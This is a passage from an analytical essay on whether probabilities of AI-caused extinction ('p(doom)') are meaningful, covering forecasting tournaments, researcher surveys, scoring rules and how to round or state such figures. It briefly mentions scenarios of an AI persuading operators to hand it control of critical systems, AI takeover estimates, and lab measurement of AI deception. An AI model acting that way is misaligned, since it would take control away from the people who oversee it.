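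Calling the figure a personal belief doesn't avoid the problem. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability needs a reference class for one-off events. Before you can say how strongly you expect AI to cause extinction, you have to decide what kind of event that would be. The probability depends on whether you class it as "new technology going wrong" or "species-level catastrophe", and no principle determines which description to use.

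Defenders of forecasting reply that people make useful forecasts without close precedents. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 45 percent in late January. It reached 70 percent on 11 February, when some commentators were still sure there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence against the claim that unusual events can't be forecast at all. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the forecasters could follow reports of troops gathering at the border, and because one success picked out afterwards doesn't show how accurate such forecasts are on average.

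Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. If so, it is a reason to put a very wide margin on any estimate, but refusing to give one requires a further argument.

### No theory to calculate from

In a story by Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes says he has a two-thirds chance of catching a burglar that night. He can be so exact because he has deduced that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes can predict how the burglar will behave, but he doesn't know which bust holds the jewel.

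Asteroids are the closest real example Narayanan and Kapoor can find among the threats to humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how impact frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have observed. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy world agriculture. A probability can therefore be well founded even if nobody has ever seen the event.

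No such theory connects what researchers know about AI to extinction. Some people have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI. The Cosmos Institute contrasts forecasts of extinction with forecasts of Covid deaths. Epidemiologists fed hospital data into models that predicted deaths, then compared the predictions with actual deaths. Researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people in a laboratory test, but they have no tested model that turns that rate into a probability of extinction.

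One reply is to break the question into parts, as Carlsmith did with his six steps. The parts are still guesses, but a critic can dispute one of them and see how much the total changes. In a comment on Marcus's *p(doom)*, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student who works on such calculations, suggests asking AI researchers about the technical steps and economists about the economic ones. Breaking up the question doesn't supply the missing theory, but it gives the public something to inspect, and Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence.

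Even a good theory leaves some guesswork, because it may be wrong, as Yampolskiy's argument may be. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but you think there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly mistaken and the risk is really one in a hundred. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the model's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom on this point and add that no model can calculate the probability of its own failure. They are right, but the same is true of models of asteroid risk, so the difference between a calculated risk and a guessed one is less sharp than it looks.

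### Estimates that differ a hundredfold

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the most careful attempt to collect such guesses. It brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI and other dangers and paid them for persuading one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table gives their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them. The middle half of each group's answers lies between the lower and upper quartiles.

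| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of argument, the experts' upper-quartile estimate was still at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group persuaded the other much. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been patiently weighing evidence about the future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Consistent with this second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

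Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer. Participants suggested that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving it control. It might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament gives the clearest sign that people can produce these numbers without having an opinion. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The examples given with the question may explain part of the gap. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament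 participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that everyone is guessing. The Cosmos Institute asks readers to imagine cardiologists who see the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 percent. We would distrust them, but mainly because cardiologists have seen what happened to thousands of earlier patients and ought to agree. When evidence is scarce, sensible people can weigh it very differently. An outsider still has little reason to trust any one of their figures, which is enough to support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

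### The researchers who wouldn't answer

The AI Impacts survey that produced the 16.2 percent figure had far more respondents than the tournament but required much less of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, for reasons he gives in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Some asked respondents to suppose that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions.

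His complaint about the lack of analysis is hard to answer. The complaint about the built-in assumption matters less for the 16.2 percent average, because the question behind that figure didn't include the assumption, and the question that did include it produced a lower average, 9 percent.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond to her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She told Scientific American that such surveys may attract junior people, who get fewer emails, and people who are keen to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Any of this could bias the average, though junior researchers aren't necessarily more worried than senior ones. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey asked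 about extinction without saying how AI would cause it.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern. A survey can help answer that question, even if it can't measure the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average researchers' answers. That advice seems right for an official who wants to know how large the danger is, but too strong for one who wants to know whether researchers are worried.

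The essay also gives reasons to expect the answers to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that may reasonably fear it. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about human extinction. Among people concerned with AI safety, a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them out.

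### How the tournament's forecasters have done since

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The tournament's own results have since weakened the case for this choice. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups had been almost equally accurate on those questions.

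The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

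The results don't show whose extinction estimate to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. Readers therefore can't choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent by siding with the better forecasters, at least until more questions resolve in 2030. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress and may also underestimate the risk of extinction, but a person can expect rapid progress and also expect people to handle it well.

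Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts makes estimates of extinction more accurate, since the forecasters may share the same biases. On the tournament's short-run questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. It also could not correct for progress in AI that both groups had underestimated.

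### Two forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1 percent

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and another at one in a million, and the first has the better record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better record is no reason to prefer 1 percent, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize forecasters who habitually overestimate rare events.

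They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she says "1 percent" whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

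The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, someone who says 90 percent scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used for the officials' answers, penalizes confident mistakes less. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would need about a hundred million forecasts each under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

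These totals assume that F and G answer different questions. F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is 0.000025 points per question, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about half a point, so detecting the advantage takes an enormous number of questions. The essay's figures are deliberately rough, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

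In a tournament, however, people usually answer the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out when we compare their scores. F and G give identical answers whenever the true probability is 1 percent or more, so their scores can differ only on questions where it is lower.

Of 100,000 shared questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1 percent. Their average is half a percent, so about five of these events happen. F gains about 0.005 points on G for each one that doesn't happen, because he gave it a lower probability, and this adds up to about 5 points over some 995 questions. He loses about half a point each time one does happen, or 2.5 points in total. He should therefore finish about 2.5 points ahead, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. That gives him roughly a 94 percent chance of winning, so a 95 percent chance would take slightly more than 100,000 questions.

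If G never gives a probability below *e*, F's average lead per question is about *e*²/4, and the variance of that lead is also about *e*²/4. After *N* questions, the expected lead divided by its standard deviation is *e*√*N*/2. For F to have a 95 percent chance of winning, this ratio must reach 1.645, so *N* is (3.29/*e*)², or about 108,000 when *e* is 0.01. This assumes the lead follows a bell curve, which is a crude approximation when only about five rare events occur. An exact calculation raises *N* to about 140,000. For the Brier score, the average lead is *e*³/3 and the variance is *e*⁴/3, so the bell-curve approximation gives about 80,000 questions.

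A hundred thousand questions is still more than anyone will answer, and the tournament had 172. But nearly all of them are wasted. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, about 1,100 to 1,400 questions would be enough. A larger error takes even fewer questions to detect. Suppose G says "1 percent" for each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if G were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent.

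Researchers can therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events if forecasters answer the same questions and enough of those questions are long shots. This removes one of the essay's barriers but leaves another. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe him, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. Similarly, a forecaster who did well on 1,400 long shots about earthquakes and elections would show that she can handle small probabilities, but not that she understands AI.

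Narayanan and Kapoor make another argument about scoring that seems weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But her best report under either score is the average of the probabilities she considers possible, weighted by how plausible she finds each one. If she thinks 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent are equally plausible, she should report about 3.4 percent. This is far above the middle value, which they suggest may be closer to her "true belief". But 3.4 percent of the payout is also the fair price of a bet on the event, as in the example of the two urns, so the figure is hard to call inflated.

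Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so for its long-range questions the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. This method had worked well for forecasts about Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published medians will give everyone an obvious answer to copy. Forecasters in future tournaments might then agree more closely without having learned anything about AI.

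### Evidence that fits every theory

The Cosmos Institute argues that a probability is useful only if people can check it against the world and correct it, and that p(doom) fails this test because it is compatible with either outcome. By contrast, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, anyone who doubted him could redo the sums.

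A single forecast of the chance of rain is unfalsifiable too, but the Cosmos Institute accepts such forecasts because others can check the forecaster's whole record. Its complaint about p(doom) must then be that a forecaster's record on other questions doesn't show how reliable their extinction forecasts are. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint, and calling p(doom) unfalsifiable adds little to it.

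*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) goes further and argues that even perfect reasoners might never agree. For asteroids, new data push everyone towards the same narrow estimate. For AI, according to the essay, another year without disaster fits both a theory that predicts eventual disaster and one that doesn't. Suppose one person gives the pessimistic theory odds of 9 to 1 and another gives it 1 to 9. Each should multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the pessimistic theory than under the other. If both theories predicted a quiet year equally well, the ratio is 1, and the two people remain at 90 and 10 percent.

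New evidence could even increase their disagreement. In an example from the same essay, an AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One person takes this as a sign that the system is becoming too capable to control, while the other takes it as a warning that will push governments to regulate in time.

The tournament lends this some support. The forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If they expect much the same things in the next few years, events in those years won't settle their disagreement. But the likelihood ratio need not be exactly 1. Each safe year makes a theory that predicts an early disaster less credible, and theories can also make different predictions about things that researchers can test, such as whether a training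 method makes AI systems more honest. The mathematics shows only that people can't settle their differences if the available evidence fits their theories equally well, and whether it does in the case of AI is an open question.

### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about officials who multiply a guess by an enormous loss. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development, while a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000. If nobody can tell which probability is right, multiplying only makes a guess look like a reason to act. Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times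 lower.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already answered part of this argument in 2023. He finds it hard to imagine a realistic way for AI to kill everyone soon, and worries more about catastrophes that kill perhaps 1 percent of people. But he thinks that dismissing a risk because nobody can estimate it confuses what we know with what can happen. He writes that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction," and argues that we should take precautions against synthetic biology even though nobody can estimate the chance that it will kill us all.

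He is right that failing to estimate a risk doesn't remove it, but that doesn't determine how much precaution to take. We can't estimate the risk of an alien invasion either, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments sensibly don't worry much about it. Anyone who wants governments to prepare for dangerous AI but not for aliens is judging dangerous AI to be more likely.

A decision implies this kind of judgement even if nobody states a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £1,000 billion. The rule is worth its price if the probability of the disaster is above 0.2 percent. A government that considers only these costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were below 0.2 percent, even if it says forecasting is impossible. Its decision doesn't reveal a more precise estimate than that. A government might also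 reject the rule for another reason, such as doubting that it would work.

In his comment on Marcus's essay, Englander recommends first finding the probabilities at which a decision would change. If a government would do the same thing at any probability between 10 and 90 percent, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, it has no reason to refine the estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose to avoid choosing a figure by adopting policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether such policies should also work well if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk, given how little they think anyone can predict. In the essay, they say they will argue for that claim later. They also say that people who want to restrict others' freedom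 must justify their estimates first. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

The Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, begin with cheap steps that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observable harms would make them do more. This is sensible advice for AI too. But pandemics have happened many times, so nobody has to be persuaded that another is possible. Deciding how to divide a limited budget between pandemics and AI also requires at least a rough comparison of the two risks.

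### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, also wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. The Cosmos Institute gives his own estimate as roughly 95 to 100 percent, so he is not objecting that others exaggerate the risk. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons.

A single probability of extinction hides the most useful information, because the probability depends on what people do. People with the same figure can also have completely different views. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 25 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligent AI this century, and an 80 percent chance that it would kill everyone if built. Bob is sure that somebody will build it, but puts the chance that it would kill everyone at 20 percent. Both have a p(doom) of 20 percent. But news of a technical breakthrough should alarm Alice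 far more than Bob, and they would probably disagree about what to do.

Yudkowsky also thinks that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully, and that turning a vague intuition into a number may distort the intuition. He says the number has become something like an astrological sign. Marcus describes a workshop near San Francisco where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). Neel Nanda, who has elsewhere given a figure of 10 percent or more, once declined to give an interviewer a number because he wasn't very confident in his answer and because asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

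Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for a probability. Their answer tells you more about how they think the danger works. But commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* point out that several different policies might each be enough, in which case none of them is necessary. One also asks whether "prevent" means reducing the probability to 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent. A full answer would therefore still need a probability.

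Other people who fear AI have a more practical objection. *Stop talking about p(doom)* says that opponents can easily dismiss the figure as made up, and that explaining probability theory to them only makes things worse. It recommends plain language, such as "It's risky", for a general audience. A commenter there thinks the opponents have a point, because somebody who gives bad odds on sport loses money, whereas people who say that others underestimate p(doom) are asking for resources now and don't expect to be alive if they are right. *In partial defence of p(doom)* replies that the figure is useful for starting a conversation about why someone believes it. The phrase "quite likely" might serve that purpose almost as well.

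### No number, or fewer digits

The claim that "there is no basis for any number" means that the evidence gives no more reason to believe 10 percent than one in a billion or 99.9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example suggests that they don't believe anything so strong. There is no reference class for alien landings, no theory to calculate from and no forecaster with a relevant record, yet they expect readers to reject 80 percent at once. The lack of evidence for that figure wouldn't be enough to justify carrying on as normal, which makes sense only if you think a landing is much less likely than 80 percent.

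The claim that there is no basis for this many digits is much easier to defend, because it follows from the disagreement alone. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent correctly summarizes their answers, but it is too precise as an estimate of the danger, since a quarter of them said 1 percent or more and another quarter said almost zero. Marcus quotes Katja Grace, who arrived at 19 percent after a long calculation and then told people not to listen to the figure very much because she might change it tomorrow. Her argument could give someone a reason to believe "about one in five" instead of "one in a thousand", but hardly a reason to believe 19 percent instead of 18.

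## Rounding the number

Rounding a probability makes it less accurate only if the removed digits carried information. Nobody can check this for a single forecast of extinction, but a researcher can take thousands of forecasts whose outcomes are known within a few months, round them all, and see whether they become less accurate.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

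Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, which correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3. With two bins, every forecast above 50 became 75, as if the forecaster had said only that the event was likely. They then calculated how much the rounding worsened the Brier score for each question. The table gives the average loss.

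| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, narrower at the ends | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bins | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Rounding to seven bins made ordinary forecasters' scores only 1.9 percent worse, which could be chance. The superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year, lost much more. Their percentage losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so close to zero. If a superforecaster says 2 percent and the event doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal bins changes her forecast to 7.1 percent and her score to 0.0051, which is almost thirteen times as bad but still very good. A few questions also pull the averages up. With two bins, the superforecasters'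 median loss was 142 percent.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bins at which rounding no longer made the forecasts detectably worse. The average was 6.1 bins per question for forecasters as a whole, and 11.3 for individual superforecasters. Each of eleven equal bins is about nine percentage points wide, so this is evidence that superforecasters can usefully distinguish 15 percent from 25, but not 16 from 16.2. Finer distinctions may still be useful, because the test can miss a small loss in accuracy. About half of the volunteers' forecasts were already multiples of ten, and another quarter were multiples of five.

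The value of the digits also depended on where the forecast fell on the scale. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts into seven equal bins, those near 50 percent became only 1.8 percent worse on average, while those below about 15 percent became 86 percent worse. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on a typical question, presumably because many of them were overconfident. The digits in a forecast near zero are therefore worth keeping if the forecaster has an excellent record, but perhaps not otherwise.

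### From 76 days to a century

Participants in a forecasting tournament gave useful probabilities for questions about unique events, such as Russia's 2012 presidential election. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether anyone can assign probabilities to such events.

The short time horizon of these forecasts is a better reason to doubt that the results carry over to extinction. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot describe forecasts that look several years ahead. They found similar results for shorter and longer periods within the tournament, but a difference of a few months is weak evidence about forecasts over a century. The organisers also needed questions with clear answers, and the question of "severe disempowerment" may never have one. The volunteers could also learn from their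 mistakes as questions closed.

The benefit of an extra digit also shows up only when scores are averaged over many questions. If someone rounds 16.2 percent down to 15 and the event doesn't happen, her Brier score improves from 0.0262 to 0.0225. Rounding down worsens her score only if the event happens.

If the right probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². If her unrounded forecast is exactly right, which is the assumption most favourable to keeping the decimal, rounding adds the square of the amount she rounds by. Going from 16.2 percent to 15 adds 0.000144 to an expected score of about 0.136, an increase of roughly a tenth of one percent.

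### Half a significant figure

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published estimates that put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future in that time. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and described them as best guesses, not the output of a calibrated model. He added that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new.

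Half a significant figure is presumably a joke, but it has a fairly natural meaning. With one significant figure, you can choose from nine values in each power of ten, such as the whole percentages from 1 to 9. With half of one, you might have about three, such as 1, 2 and 5 percent, then 10, 20 and 50. On that scale, Christiano's 22 percent becomes 20 and his 46 becomes 50.

Christiano's daily changes suggest a similar margin. As odds, 33, 50 and 66 percent are about 1 to 2, 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the odds double at each step. If the odds behind his 22 percent estimate halved or doubled, the estimate would range from about 12 to 36 percent. He didn't say that it varies this much, but if it does, the second digit is meaningless.

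Paul Christiano probably wrote 22 percent instead of 20 because the parts had to add up. The total combines 15 percent for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7 percent for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns his list of probabilities into diagrams. Keeping the digits lets readers check the sum, which is a good reason to publish them.

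But people are also more tempted to do arithmetic with a probability when it is stated in digits. One reader divided Christiano's 20 percent by his 46 percent to get 43 percent, multiplied that by a guess of 70 percent, and concluded that Christiano probably put the chance of extinction by 2050, given doom, below 30 percent. A calculation like this might be worth trying, but each of its inputs had only half a significant figure.

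### Four ways to round 16.2 percent

Rounding to 16 percent removes only the digit that is hardest to defend. The rounded figure is a fair record of the average answer in the AI Impacts survey, but it is still too precise as a statement of what AI researchers think, because the average depended so much on the sample and the wording.

"About 15 percent" covers 12.5 to 17.5 if the speaker is rounding to the nearest five. That seems about right for one person's opinion, but it is too coarse for comparing surveys. The mean in the later AI Impacts survey was 18.3 percent, up from 16.2. Rounded to the nearest five, those figures become 20 and 15, so a rise of 2.1 points would look like a rise of five. It is better to subtract before rounding and report a rise of about two points.

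By the usual half-unit rule, "one in six" is more exact than "about 15 percent", though it may sound rougher. It covers the range from 1 in 6.5 to 1 in 5.5, or 15.4 to 18.2 percent. Ord meant something much vaguer by it and had to tell his readers so.

Applying Ord's margin, three times too high or too low, to 16.2 percent gives "between one in twenty and one in two." Of the four, this range best shows how little anyone knows, but it leaves out the best guess. A reader who takes the halfway point between 5 and 50 percent will get 27.5 percent. Few readers will multiply the two ends and take the square root, which would bring them back to about 16 percent.

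Whichever wording a speaker chooses, she should round only the final result. Three of Carlsmith's six probabilities end in a five. If he had rounded those to the nearest ten before multiplying, his result would have changed from 5.1 percent to 6.3 percent if he rounded all three up, or to 4.1 percent if he rounded all three down.

### Why whole percentages fail for small risks

Participants in the kidney cancer experiment found whole numbers slightly more believable than decimals, but whole percentages cannot express the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI, 0.38 percent. It rounds to zero, which would mean that AI certainly won't cause extinction. Rounding could therefore reverse a decision. If a safety rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only when the risk is above 0.2 percent, the original estimate would justify the rule, but the rounded one would lead to its rejection.

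The Brier score barely penalizes this mistake. By the formula above, the penalty for rounding 0.38 percent to zero is only a tenth of the penalty for rounding 16.2 percent to 15 percent. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Friedman and colleagues relied mainly on the Brier score, so the losses they report probably understate the harm of rounding very small risks.

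Rounding to a whole percent can move a figure by up to half a percentage point, which matters little for 50 percent but is larger than 0.38 percent itself. Rounding by ratio keeps the error in proportion to the number. One easy way is to allow only 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten (such as 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 20) and choose the value closest by ratio. For example, 0.38 is 1.9 times 0.2, but 0.5 is only 1.3 times 0.38, so 0.38 percent becomes 0.5 percent. The table shows the survey average and three of the tournament's estimates rounded both ways.

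| Estimate | Nearest whole percent | Rounded by ratio | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 0% | 0.5% | one in 200 |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 3% | 2% | one in 50 |
| 12% (AI experts' upper quartile) | 12% | 10% | one in 10 |
| 16.2% (survey average) | 16% | 20% | one in 5 |

Rounding by ratio on this scale never changes a number by more than a factor of about 1.6, well below Ord's margin of a factor of three. But the scale is coarse enough that rounding cuts the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' from about eight to four. A speaker who needs to preserve such a gap could keep one significant figure and say 0.4 and 3 percent. For 16.2 percent, "about 15" is closer than the 20 that both methods give, and just as easy to say.

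The tournament gives some support for finer steps near zero. The seven bins with narrow ends come from guidelines for American intelligence analysts, in which "remote" means 1 to 5 percent. Superforecasters lost 6.1 percent with these bins, compared with 40.4 percent with seven equal ones. But even the narrow bins are too coarse for extinction, because an analyst would use "remote" for both 0.38 percent and 4 percent.

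Many people already round probabilities less near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analyzed answers to the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. About half of the respondents rounded this way, and only about 5 percent did the opposite.

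For probabilities close to 100 percent, the number to round is the chance of survival. Raising a p(doom) from 99 to 99.5 percent halves humanity's chance of surviving, and rounding 99.6 percent to the nearest whole number reduces it to zero. Rounding by ratio doesn't change Yampolskiy's 99.999999 percent, because the chance of survival it leaves, one in a hundred million, is already round. Anyone who objects to his figure has to object to how sure he is.

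### When 50 percent means "no idea"

Rounding can also make a considered estimate look like a guess, most clearly at 50 percent. In Scientific American's *The problem with failing to admit we don't know*, people say "50–50" before a coin is tossed and again after it has landed out of their sight, when the number describes their own ignorance rather than the coin.

Some people answer 50 percent when the real chance is far from one half. Several surveys that asked for the probabilities of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, received a surprising number of answers of exactly 50. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that the excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with the possible answers marked on it. They concluded that people who have to supply their own number sometimes write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", by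 which they mean that they have no idea.

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50 percent were more likely to say they didn't know. The probabilities given by people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they contained less information about the risk.

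Respondents who write 50 percent to mean "no idea" could affect the results of a survey of AI researchers more than any decimal place. If one respondent in ten did this but would have said 5 percent after some thought, the average would be 4.5 points higher as a result. Nobody knows how many of the 1,321 researchers did this, if any, and people who work with probabilities may be less prone to it.

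These experiments tested what people mean when they say 50 percent, not how they interpret it when someone else says it. Still, a listener who uses the number this way may assume that others do too. If she learns only that Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, she can't tell whether he has weighed the arguments and found them balanced or has no idea.

A speaker's rounding habits can help in interpreting other round numbers. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how finely she rounds, then replacing each answer with an interval. If she gives only multiples of ten, her "30 percent" becomes 25 to 35 percent. Giustinelli and colleagues found that in the 2014 Health and Retirement Study, about 5 percent of respondents used only 0, 50 and 100, a third went no finer than tens,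 and 43 percent went no finer than fives. About 18 percent gave at least one answer that wasn't a multiple of five.

Carlsmith's six probabilities are all multiples of five, so this method would treat his 40 percent as 37.5 to 42.5. The method detects only how finely people write their numbers, so it would badly misjudge how firmly Christiano believes his. Because his figures include 7 and 22 percent, it would class him as someone who rounds small probabilities to the nearest percent and read his 22 as 21.5 to 22.5.

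Listeners who take a round number as an admission of ignorance will also often be mistaken. In *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) report on a survey in which German households explained why they had rounded their probabilities for future inflation. Only 14 percent said it was because they were uncertain. Most had rounded to keep the answer simple or because they actually believed the round number. Rounding was still correlated with uncertainty in the survey, so a round answer is some, but weak, evidence of doubt.

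Someone who has arrived at 10 percent after years of thought shouldn't say 11 to show that the estimate is considered. She can say so directly and give her main reason. Replacing the number with a word would probably make things worse. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found, in an experiment with 1,202 people, that verbal probabilities were more prone than numerical ones to the same excess of fifty-fifty answers.

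## Giving a range

When a speaker rounds 16.2 percent to "about 15", listeners have to guess how far off she might be. A range such as "5 to 30 percent" seems to give them that information, but a range can mean several things, and speakers seldom say which they intend.

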